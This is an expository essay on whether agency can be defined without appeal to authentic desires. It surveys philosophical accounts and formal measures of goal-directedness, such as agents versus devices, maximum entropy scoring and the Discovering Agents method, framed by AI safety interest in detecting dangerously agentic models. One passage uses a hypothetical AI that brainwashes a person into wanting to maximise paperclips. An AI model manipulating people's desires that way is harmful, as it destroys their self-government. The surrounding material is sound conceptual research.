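# Can agency be defined without appeal to an agent's authentic desires? Formal accounts and their difficulties

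## What would a definition of agency have to do?

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is a being or system that has this capacity. The word marks a familiar distinction between what someone does and what merely happens to them. If a gust of wind knocks a woman to the ground, the fall happens to her, but getting up again is something she does. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022), starts from examples like these and then declines to define the term, because the short definitions he considers fail in one of two ways. Some are uninformative, such as "the capacity to do things". Others are too broad. If an agent is whatever makes things happen, then the sun is an agent when it burns someone's skin, and so is the vinegar that curdles milk.

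Longer definitions usually mention the agent's goals, desires or preferences, which raises a further difficulty. People are often unsure what they want, say one thing and do another, and want some things only because someone else influenced them. If defining agency required knowing what each agent really wants, a precise definition would have to wait for a theory of authentic desire, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

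AI safety researchers have a practical interest in how agency is defined. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, want to understand agency better so that they can judge whether a machine-learning model is dangerously agentic and help preserve human agency.

### Three things called agency

Those two purposes call for different concepts. A dangerously agentic program pursues some goal too effectively. A person who loses her agency may still pursue goals as effectively as ever, but she has lost some kind of authority over them. Most philosophers of action use the word in a third sense, to mean doing things on purpose.

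Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is well explained as the pursuit of some goal. The system need not be conscious or approve of the goal. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give the example of a sponge larva, which has only a precursor to a nervous system but swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef. A grain of sand in the same current might trace a similar path, but the current alone best explains its movement, whereas the larva's path is best explained by a task it uses its resources to accomplish.

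An intentional action is done for a reason, in order to bring something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry gives the example of a person who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. She turns on the light intentionally, but alerting the burglar is a side effect, and she may not know he is there.

Agency in the sense of self-government means acting on desires that are one's own. People use this sense when they say that a drug or a cult robbed someone of agency. The standard example is the unwilling addict from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article, which is summarised in Pomona College course notes. The addict wants the drug but also wants not to want it. When he takes it, he can say that he is moved by "a force other than his own".

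A definition of one of these need not work for another. The essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* gives the example of an AI that brainwashes a person into deeply wanting to maximise paperclips, after which the person carries out a clever plan to do so. One proposed definition, "Vingean agency", counts something as an agent when an observer can predict the ends it reaches more easily than the means it will use. The brainwashed person counts as an agent under this definition, provided the plan is clever enough, yet most people would say that the brainwashing took away the person's agency. The definition may be a good one for goal-directedness, but it does not capture the loss of self-government. Nor does a definition of self-government help with the larva. Ferrero holds that questions of authenticity and self-governance arise only for what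 he calls full-blooded agency, the human kind, which includes long-term planning, giving reasons and reflecting on one's own aims.

Some of the disagreement in the literature comes from this. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to human beings. Chai and Railton suggest giving up the search for a canonical definition and instead placing each system in a space of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. This works well for comparing a robot vacuum cleaner with a person, but less well for the paperclip maker, who could score high on the first six. Chai and Railton describe autonomy as exercising the other capacities without external control or intervention, so the paperclip maker's score on it depends on whether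 an intervention that ended last week still counts.

### The standard theory, and where desire enters

The most widely held philosophical account defines agency in terms of intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it into a standard conception and a standard theory. According to the standard conception, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for a reason. Unintended doings, such as alerting a burglar by turning on a light, still count as actions because they derive from something the agent did intentionally. The standard theory, which goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson, adds that the right mental states make an act intentional by causing it in the right way.

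The right states are those that make sense of the act from the agent's point of view, typically a desire and a belief. In Ferrero's example, someone reaches for a glass of water because she wants to quench her thirst and believes that stretching out her arm will let her do it. If she lacked either the desire or the belief, her movement would make no sense. Many philosophers now think that intentions are a further kind of state that can't be reduced to desires and beliefs, but adding them doesn't change the theory's basic structure.

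In the standard theory, therefore, a desire helps cause the act and helps make it intelligible. It can do both even if the agent does not approve of it or did not acquire it in a respectable way. When Frankfurt's unwilling addict reaches for the drug, he satisfies the theory as fully as the thirsty woman does. David Velleman considers this a basic flaw because the theory seems to him to leave the agent out of the action. Alfred Mele replies that the theory was only meant to explain intentional action, and that the addict does take part in what he does, though defectively. Mele's reply looks right once the senses of agency are distinguished, and it means that the standard theory requires desires but does not require them to be authentic.

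### Attributed goals and authentic desires

Some accounts of agency may not even need real desires, in the sense of states inside the agent. Most supporters of the standard theory hold that talk of beliefs and desires is appropriate only where the right internal states exist. Daniel Dennett disagrees. His "intentional stance" is the practice of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and he thinks the success of the predictions justifies the treatment. An attributed goal is one that an observer ascribes on these grounds. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes the similar view that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

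An authentic desire is one that counts as the person's own, as opposed to one that is compulsive, implanted or disowned. Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire authentic, with some looking to the person's endorsement of it and others to its history. Whatever the answer, judging whether a desire is authentic requires different evidence from judging whether a goal has been correctly attributed. If an observer attributes a goal and the predictions keep failing, the attribution was a bad one, but a desire can be inauthentic even when every prediction based on it comes true.

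In a hypothetical case, a woman called Mara gambles most evenings, although she tells her friends and herself that she wants to stop. In a second version, someone secretly implanted her wish to gamble. This Mara doesn't know about the implantation and has no complaint about the wish. She studies the odds, manages her money and arranges her week around the casino. The second version is an implanted-desire case, in which a person skilfully pursues a desire that someone else secretly put there.

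An observer who had only a record of their evenings would attribute the same goal to both Maras and to a third woman who simply likes to gamble, and would be right to do so. All three also seem to act intentionally, since each places her bets for a reason. They differ only in self-government, which is in doubt for the first Mara because she objects to the desire that moves her, and for the second because of where her desire came from, though she has no objection to it.

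Not everyone would grant that the second Mara acts intentionally. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that when direct manipulation is part of the causal process behind an act, that process is no longer an exercise of the person's intentional agency. It is unclear how far the argument applies to Mara, because it would fit a manipulator who steered each bet better than one who implanted a wish years ago and has not been near her since.

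### Utility functions, policies and causal models

Formal accounts replace "goal" and "desire" with mathematical objects. A small example from MacDermott and colleagues introduces them. Mr Jones has a lawn and a sprinkler, which he can turn on or leave off each day.

A causal model is a set of variables with arrows showing which affects which. Here the sprinkler and the type of grass both have arrows to the colour of the lawn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary grass is green with probability 0.9 if Mr Jones waters it and 0.2 if he does not. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent favours. Mr Jones's might give 10 for a green lawn and 0 for a brown one, minus 1 for the trouble of watering. A policy specifies what he does in each situation, or the probability of each action. The best policy has the highest average utility, with each outcome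 weighted by its probability. For ordinary grass, watering averages 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 and leaving the sprinkler off averages 0.2 × 10 = 2, so he waters.

A causal model lets us work out what would happen under an intervention, which changes one part of a system and leaves the rest alone. Suppose a contractor replaces Mr Jones's lawn with a hardy grass that is green with probability 0.9 whether or not anyone waters it. Watering still has an expected utility of 8, but doing nothing now has an expected utility of 9. If Mr Jones learns of the change and stops watering, he was watering for the sake of the green lawn. MacDermott and colleagues treat this kind of adaptation as the most important mark of a goal-directed agent. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, applies the same test to a thermostat by connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat does not adapt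 to the new wiring, so when the room cools, it turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder.

The arithmetic does not guarantee that the utility function is the one Mr Jones would recognise. Imagine a second man who wants a brown lawn and wrongly believes that water turns ordinary grass brown, with the same probabilities and the same dislike of the chore. His sums also come to 8 and 2, so he waters too. As Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a model with a goal, and observation cannot identify the right pair without further assumptions. Mara's case adds another gap. An observer could assign a high utility to an evening at the tables and check it against her policy night after night, but the number would be the same whether she loves gambling, hates that she does it, or got the wish from a stranger.

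### Four demands on a definition

A definition of agency should be precise, classify the clear cases correctly, avoid assuming the notion it is supposed to explain, and yield the same result no matter who applies it. Someone who complains that a definition is not rigorous might have any of these four requirements in mind.

Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a loose concept by an exact one "explication", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists his criteria for it as exactness, similarity to the original concept, fruitfulness and simplicity. A definition can be exact and still differ from the original concept. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* discusses definitions on which a system optimises for a goal if and only if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system did not exist or somebody scrambled its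 parts at random. On these definitions, the cap on a bottle of water lying on its side optimises for keeping water in the bottle, because the water would run out without it.

That test is precise once we have a measure of the goal and a way of scrambling the parts, but it wrongly counts a bottle cap as an optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) uses the same example to distinguish producing an outcome from optimising for it: people designed the cap to hold water, but the cap itself runs no optimising process. The test also excludes some things that do optimise. Suppose a gardener waters a lawn while a neighbour stands by, ready to do exactly the same if the gardener were not there. Without the gardener, the lawn would be just as green, so by this definition the gardener was not optimising for a green lawn.

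The demand covers only clear cases, and a robot vacuum cleaner is not one. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is a low-level agent. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, require an agent to maintain itself through its own metabolism, so bacteria qualify and existing machines do not. A definition should be rejected for counting the bottle cap as an agent, but not for taking either side on the vacuum cleaner.

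Circularity is easier to miss, because it usually enters through an everyday word. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) offers a working definition that includes a goal specification, and explains the goal as what the agent "is trying to achieve". But only agents try to achieve things, so the explanation already assumes agency. This may not matter to an engineer whose users type in the goal, and the paper presents its definition as a conceptual decomposition, leaving a rigorous formal model for future research. The circularity is more direct when the thing being defined is self-government. Defining it as "acting on desires that are one's own" doesn't help unless "one's own" can be explained without appealing to self-government.

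The demand that observers agree is the most contested. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that any verdict on agency presupposes a frame, meaning the observer's prior choices about where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which causal variables describe it, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. For example, if Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model where his only decision is whether to water, but plenty in a model that includes walking around the garden. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of perspective and not an objective feature of a system.

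The objection is strongest if the choice of frame is arbitrary. A weaker demand would be only that observers who adopt the same frame reach the same verdict, much as two people can agree on a train's speed once they agree what to measure it against. This seems enough for Mr Jones, since nobody minds saying which decisions are in the model. It is less satisfactory for Mara, because if one observer's frame starts this morning and another's goes back to the implantation, they could accept all the same facts about her and still disagree about whether she governs herself.

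## Can behaviour alone show that something is an agent?

If an attributed goal only has to predict what a system does, an observer should be able to identify agents by watching how systems behave. Most attempts to explain how this would work start from Dennett's intentional stance.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict a system's behaviour. From the physical stance, an observer uses the system's physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, she assumes that the system will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, she works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will further its goals in the light of its beliefs. For people, she begins with a standard list of desires, such as survival, food and comfort,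 and needs a special explanation to attribute bizarre or harmful ones.

The stance therefore takes some goals for granted. Dennett (1971) had already accepted this in *Intentional Systems*, when discussing a chess-playing computer whose program was too complex even for its designers to follow. An opponent's best hope was to predict its moves by working out what the best move would be, which meant assuming that the machine was trying to win and knew where the pieces were. Beliefs and desires depend on each other in these predictions, as they did for the two men watering their lawns. For living things, Dennett bases both on the creature's needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well.

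In the 1971 article, Dennett says only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer helps to predict it, and leaves open whether it really has them. Ten years later he holds that any system this strategy, the intentional stance, predicts reliably and in detail is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". He also thinks the patterns the stance picks out are real. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, a Martian charts every physical detail of a human affair, while an Earthling predicts the outcome from what people want. Anyone who lacked the intentional stance would be unable to explain the Earthling's success.

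The intentional stance works on many things. Dennett applies it to clams, thermostats and even lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best path to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. If successful prediction were enough for agency, lightning would be an agent. A more plausible test is whether attributing goals to something predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do.

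Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, illustrate this comparison with three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its parabolic path, which Newtonian physics predicts directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. For the game-playing computer, they use the part of the Go program AlphaGo that chooses moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well.

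An animal may seek food in many different ways, prompted by different things it senses. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett doubts that physiology would reveal anything that only these behaviours share, so he groups them by their goal. A thermostat has only one way of warming a room, so there is little for a goal to group.

### Devices and agents on a grid

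Orseau and colleagues calculate whether a system's behaviour is more likely to have been produced by a device or an agent. Their system is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and the observer sees every move.

A device here is a rule that determines the triangle's next move from the kind of cell in front of it and its last move. "Turn when you face a wall, otherwise carry on" is one such rule. There are 24 combinations of cell and last move, with four possible next moves for each, so there are 4²⁴ rules, or roughly 280 trillion. The observer averages over all of them, allowing for occasional departures from each rule, and this average is the device mixture.

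An agent is a system that takes a shortest route to one of the balloons, except that with some probability ε it makes a different move. The observer averages over the four balloons and over every value of ε from 0 to 1 to get the agent mixture. If she initially thought an agent and a device equally likely, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the system is an agent is A / (A + D), where A is the probability of the observed moves under the agent mixture and D is their probability under the device mixture.

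In a made-up example, the triangle is moving down a corridor with one balloon at the far end and the other three behind it. Ten times in a row it faces an empty cell and moves forward. The device mixture initially treats all four moves as equally likely, so it gives the first move forward a probability of 1/4. This probability rises with each repetition, to 2/5, 3/6 and so on up to 10/13, and the product of all ten is 1/286. The agent mixture gives a probability of 1/4 to the right balloon and 1/11 to ten correct moves out of ten, which is the average of (1 − ε)¹⁰ over all values of ε. The product of these is 1/44, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 87 per cent.

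Now suppose that all four balloons are behind the triangle. The ten moves are the same and D is still 1/286, but A falls to about 1 in 650,000, so the odds are about 2,300 to 1 that the triangle is a device. Yet it may have been trying to reach the end of the corridor, a goal the observer had not included in her list.

For longer runs the probabilities become tiny, so Orseau and colleagues report the negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. A lower score means a better prediction, and a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Their runs gave these scores:

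| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took a roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Running in circles gives odds of nearly 300 million to 1 in favour of a device, while going straight to a balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the agent mixture still predicted it better, so a fairly incompetent agent can still be classed as an agent. A simple reaction predicts the wall-follower's moves far better than the goal of reaching any of the four balloons does. An onlooker might say that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but that was not among the goals in the agent mixture.

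In the random run, the method gives the triangle a 0.92 probability of being a device, but assigning every move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.63, better than either mixture. The method cannot classify something as neither an agent nor a device, so a high probability of being a device may mean only that the device mixture predicted the moves less badly than the agent mixture.

### When the agent may change its goal

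In another run, the triangle set off toward one balloon, turned round before reaching it and went to the green one. The device mixture scored 64.49. The agent mixture scored 30.30 if the observer let agents change goals along the way and 92.14 if she did not. The same rule therefore gives odds of about 700 trillion to 1 that the triangle is an agent if goals can change, and about a trillion to 1 that it is a device if they cannot.

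The triangle's moves were identical in both calculations, so the verdict depended entirely on what the observer allowed agents to do. Allowing changes of goal is reasonable, since people do change their minds, but if an agent could adopt a new goal at every step without penalty, almost any path would look like a series of goals faithfully pursued. Orseau and colleagues therefore give a change of goal a low probability, 1/(t + 1) at step t, so frequent changes count heavily against the agent mixture. Mara, the gambler from the previous section, might set out for the casino some evenings and turn back halfway. An observer who allows her only one goal will see her pursue it badly, while an observer who allows two will see her pursue each well for a while.

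The observer's assumptions also matter when she widens the search beyond four balloons and a few reactions. Orseau and colleagues consider all devices and goals that a computer program could express, giving a description ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ so that shorter ones count for more. If the weighting ignores computing time, the devices include programs that work out what an agent would do and then do it. An agent description can then be shorter than a device description by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the program that does the working out. If the observer penalises devices for computing time, the bias is towards agents, because their planning is not penalised, and nearly everything may look like an agent. The suggested remedy is to lower the weights of goals, for instance to 2^−2ℓ.

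The observer could not learn that the handicap should be two by watching the triangle, however long they watched. Orseau and colleagues do not claim otherwise, since they call their definition relative and their probabilities subjective. Their definition meets the requirement that observers with the same frame agree, as long as the frame includes their prior weights and their list of goals, but observers with different frames can reach different verdicts.

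### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. A decision is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it optimises that function.

To apply this, an observer needs to know how an imperfect optimiser would behave. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) This gives a range of candidate policies from the best possible to the worst, and assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. The score comes from the candidate that best predicts the system:

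score = average of [ln(probability the candidate gave to the actual choice) − ln(1 / number of options)]

With several decisions, the observer adds up the terms. A score of zero means that the goal predicts no better than guessing at random.

In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The mouse can smell where the cheese is and goes toward it with probability 0.8. The candidate policy that best predicts the mouse also goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability it assigns to the mouse's choice is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, with an average log probability of 0, so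 it scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the candidate policies include the worst possible one, which predicts this mouse perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend the result by arguing that the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with the cheese is accidental, and consistent avoidance is not accidental. For those who dislike the result, they suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse on the utility function than random choices would. The mouse that always avoids the cheese then scores −0.69 for obtaining cheese, and a mouse that goes toward it with probability 0.2 scores −0.19.

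The correction matters when asking whether the mouse wants cheese, but not when asking whether it has any goal that concerns cheese. To answer the second question, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over all utility functions on the outcome. One of those functions gives 1 for missing the cheese, and the avoider scores 0.69 on it with or without the correction.

Rescaling the utility function does not change the score, because the candidate policies already cover every level of success and doubling the utilities does not change that set. By contrast, under a standard way of predicting an imperfect optimiser, a mouse that always goes to the cheese would count as more strongly goal-directed if the utilities were 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1.

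The measure is precise, and it doesn't require the mouse to approve of its appetite or to have acquired it naturally. But it compares the goal only with random guessing, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare goals with simple reactions. A thermostat that heats exactly when the room is too cold would get the highest possible score for keeping the room near its setting. Someone who thinks goal-directedness is a matter of degree may accept this, but she can't tell from the score alone whether a simpler, mechanical description would have worked just as well.

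### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it an extra square up. The goal square is worth 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. They scored policies against this reward, and also against the utility function that made the policy look most goal-directed, as far as they could find one with a small neural network.

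One experiment used policies that departed from the best move with a set probability. As that probability rose from 0.1, the score for the stated reward fell from 2.4 to almost zero, and the score for the utility function found by the search fell from 26.1 to 0.09. Both scores should fall, because the policies were becoming less goal-directed. But even at 0.1, the utility function found by the search explained the policy about ten times as well as the reward the policy was based on, which is surprising. A likely reason is that the candidate policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these policies were as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else.

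In the other experiment, the goal region grew from one square to four and the policies were optimal. The scores for the true reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues say the score declines as the task gets easier, which is true except for the small rise at the end. They explain, sensibly, that doing well is weaker evidence of trying when many policies would do well. The search gave 34.3, 32.1, 33.6 and 35.4. An optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a goal of just those squares predicts it better than the larger region does. The search may miss the best utility function, so it gives only a lower limit, which is why its first figure is below the score for the true reward.

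These are small trials of known policies in a known world. Outside such a world, the score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer measures. If she leaves out the outcome that the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. If she includes the system's own actions among the outcomes, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues note that scoring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very informative.

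### Every system has a description as an agent

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) try to find every combination of goal and belief that an observer could consistently attribute to a system. They assume the observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, so she lacks no behavioural evidence.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), the companion paper with the proofs, describes the system's outward behaviour by a mathematical object called a transducer. A transducer gives a probability to each possible output and, after each output and input, turns into a new transducer for the next step. The observer imagines a "teleo-environment", a world that responds to the system's actions with sensory signals and sometimes registers a success that the system can't see. The observer may attribute the corresponding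 beliefs and goal to the system if no other policy would have a higher chance of succeeding at least once in that world. The imagined world need not resemble the real one, because it represents what the system supposedly believes.

Every system passes this test. In a world where success never comes, for example, all policies are equally good, so any system at all counts as optimal. McGregor and colleagues therefore ask for more, namely a world in which the system's policy is the only best one. The policies that pass are exactly those that involve no randomness. Given such a policy, the observer can imagine a world in which any departure from it destroys all hope of success. A mouse that turns left whatever it smells becomes a perfect agent that believes any other turn would ruin it. A random policy is a mixture of non-random ones, and it can't do better than the best of these, so it is never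 uniquely best. (An exception arises for systems with limited memory, for which a random policy is sometimes the only best one.)

Less contrived descriptions can also fit the same behaviour equally well. In an example adapted from the first paper, a machine has to ring a distant bell at least once. Its first attempt works nine times out of ten, but it cannot hear the result. If the attempt worked, the left button will now ring the bell again. If it failed, only the right button will ring it. The best policy is to press the right button, since ringing the bell twice achieves nothing extra. An observer could say that the machine is certain its first attempt failed, or equally well that it thinks the attempt probably worked and doesn't care about ringing the bell again. The machine presses the same button under both descriptions, even though they attribute different beliefs to it.

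McGregor and colleagues call their result on non-random policies "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", and see it as a challenge for methods like that of Orseau and colleagues, because it means that no behaviour is unique to agents. The companion paper questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle.

That goes further than the theorem does. A description can exist without being a good one, and McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework can't rank the descriptions it permits. They doubt it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it must act exactly as it does. Orseau and colleagues do have a ranking. They give less weight to goals that take more bits to write down, so a goal that lists every required move gets a small weight. The theorem rules out a test based on behaviour alone, but not one that also uses a preference for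 simple goals, which the observer has to supply.

### Missing cheese and a black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard criticize the maximum entropy measure using variations on the mouse example. The definition is easier to defend against some of these than others.

In one variation there is no cheese, so every route is equally good for obtaining it and a mouse that wanders at random behaves optimally. Every mouse still scores zero for goal-directedness toward the cheese. When all policies have the same average utility, only one level of success is possible, and the most random policy that achieves it is to choose every action by chance. That policy predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude instead that the definition makes any agent goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence. They reply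 to the calculation that zero is also the highest score available in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. The behaviours do score equally, but zero is the bottom of the scale. A stone that supposedly craves cheese but cannot move scores zero for the same reason.

The definition works less well for a mouse that methodically searches an empty grid because it falsely believes there is cheese there. Most people would say this mouse is looking for cheese, but it also scores zero because the calculation uses the world as it is. The imagined worlds of McGregor and colleagues can account for false beliefs, but they also allow all the other descriptions.

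In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any utility function its decisions cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this covers the case, because the mouse's choices lead to different states on the way to the same end. Their doubt is fair given the proposition's wording, but the proof only requires that all policies achieve the same average utility. They do here if the utility function depends only on ending up in the black hole, so the score is still zero. A mouse that always goes left might score highly for the different goal of being on the left.

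### How finely to describe a goal

The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to separate a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it, and the definition helps little here. In a grid where this piece is the only cheese and eating it always relieves hunger, all three goals give every policy the same average utility up to a change of scale, so they receive the same score. An observer could separate them by adding a second piece of cheese or some bread, but she would have to think of each distinction in advance, and there is always a finer one, such as whether the mouse would still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow.

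MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the system appears at least as goal-directed toward the nearer outcome as toward the distant one. A mouse that eats only to stave off hunger will therefore look at least as interested in eating as in avoiding hunger. This lets an observer find evidence of a long-term goal in its short-term consequences, but the score cannot show that the distant outcome is the system's ultimate goal.

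The same problem arose in the cliff experiments. When the true goal was any of four squares, that goal scored 18.9, but the search found a utility function that scored 35.4. Inferring the goal from the highest score would have given one that was too narrow.

### Two mice

The last variation puts two mice on a grid with one piece of cheese. Each smells the cheese, watches the other and decides where to go. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other needs to know whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard draw this as a graph in which each mouse's decision influences the other's, but the causal models that the measure uses do not allow such loops.

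Part of this problem comes from how the graph is drawn. If the mice move at the same moment, each can react only to the other's earlier moves, so the loop disappears once the observer labels the moves by time. She can then treat the second mouse's habits as a feature of the grid, like a wall that moves predictably, and score the first mouse as before.

This stops working if the second mouse changes its habits to suit the first one's. To calculate the score, an observer has to know what would have happened if the first mouse had followed other policies, and that now depends on how the second would have adapted. One approach from game theory is to look for an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither mouse could do better by changing only its own. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and that the observer must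 first decide whether the mice are competing or cooperating. So far, the objection has been answered only for companions with fixed habits, although companions that adapt are more common wherever people are involved.

### Behaviour in new situations

Even a well-defined score describes behaviour only in the situations the observer has sampled. MacDermott and colleagues admit that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ at the first step and so end up in different parts of the world.

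Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raises a related worry in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), an essay that presents Dennett's view to people who work on AI safety. Arguments about the danger of AI concern what a system will do in circumstances that nobody has observed, and the fact that its past behaviour fits a goal does not explain why its future behaviour should. jbkjr replies that an observer can require the attributed goal to keep predicting the system's behaviour in new circumstances, but agrees that the observer would need further assumptions about how the system works to expect this.

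A mouse that has only encountered yellow cheese might be seeking cheese or anything yellow. Its behaviour so far fits both goals equally well. An observer could find out more by putting a yellow block of wax in the grid or by examining the mouse's internal workings.

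## Does a system's inner structure settle whether it is an agent?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on experiments like putting a block of wax in the mouse's grid. An agent, roughly, is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Mr Jones qualifies if he stops watering once he learns that his new grass stays green without it. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not qualify, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

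Kenton and colleagues think that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices could miss this difference, because it is based only on what a system actually does. They add that the comparison provides little evidence when the system makes a single choice between left and right, since no description of the goal could be much shorter than a description of the choice.

### Changing what a move does

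In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30.

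Now suppose an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up where it meant to go only a quarter of the time. Choosing right now gets the cheese with probability 0.30, and choosing left with probability 0.70. Once it has learned about the new ice, a mouse that wants cheese should set off to the left so that it slides to the right. A mouse that only has a habit of turning right will keep turning right, even though both mice behaved identically on the old ice.

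To describe such experiments, Kenton and colleagues pair every ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism for whether the mouse gets the cheese is the probability that the cheese is on the right. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule.

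The two kinds of variable are easiest to tell apart if the mouse runs the same grid many times and learns only between runs. An experimenter who changes a mechanism changes it for every run, so the mouse can adjust. If she instead picks the mouse up during one run and puts it down on the left, she changes an ordinary variable, and the mouse could not have prepared for the move.

She then varies one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and draws an arrow from it to any mechanism that responds. The mouse that wants cheese changes its decision rule when she alters the ice or the location of the cheese, so she draws an arrow from each to the decision rule. She draws no arrows for the mouse with the habit.

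### From arrows to goals

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, so these arrows do not yet show what it is after. The experimenter can test whether the mouse values being in a particular position for its own sake by handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in the model, so the arrow from the cheese remains under this test.

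The experimenter also checks that the mouse responds because of what its choice brings about. If she sets the mouse's position by tossing a coin, regardless of its choice, a mouse that wants cheese no longer has a reason to adjust its rule when the cheese moves. An arrow that survives the earlier test but disappears in this one is called "terminal". The variable at its start is labelled "utility" and the variable at its end is labelled "decision". Here the utility is getting the cheese and the decision is the mouse's choice, so the experimenter has identified an agent and its goal without assuming either.

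Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure labels everything correctly under certain assumptions. The main ones are that agents always choose the best policy available, never switch between equally good policies without a reason, and are the only things whose mechanisms respond in this terminal way. Under weaker conditions the procedure still finds the decisions, but it may also label other things as decisions. The theorem therefore shows that the method works for ideal agents, but real mice don't meet all of its assumptions.

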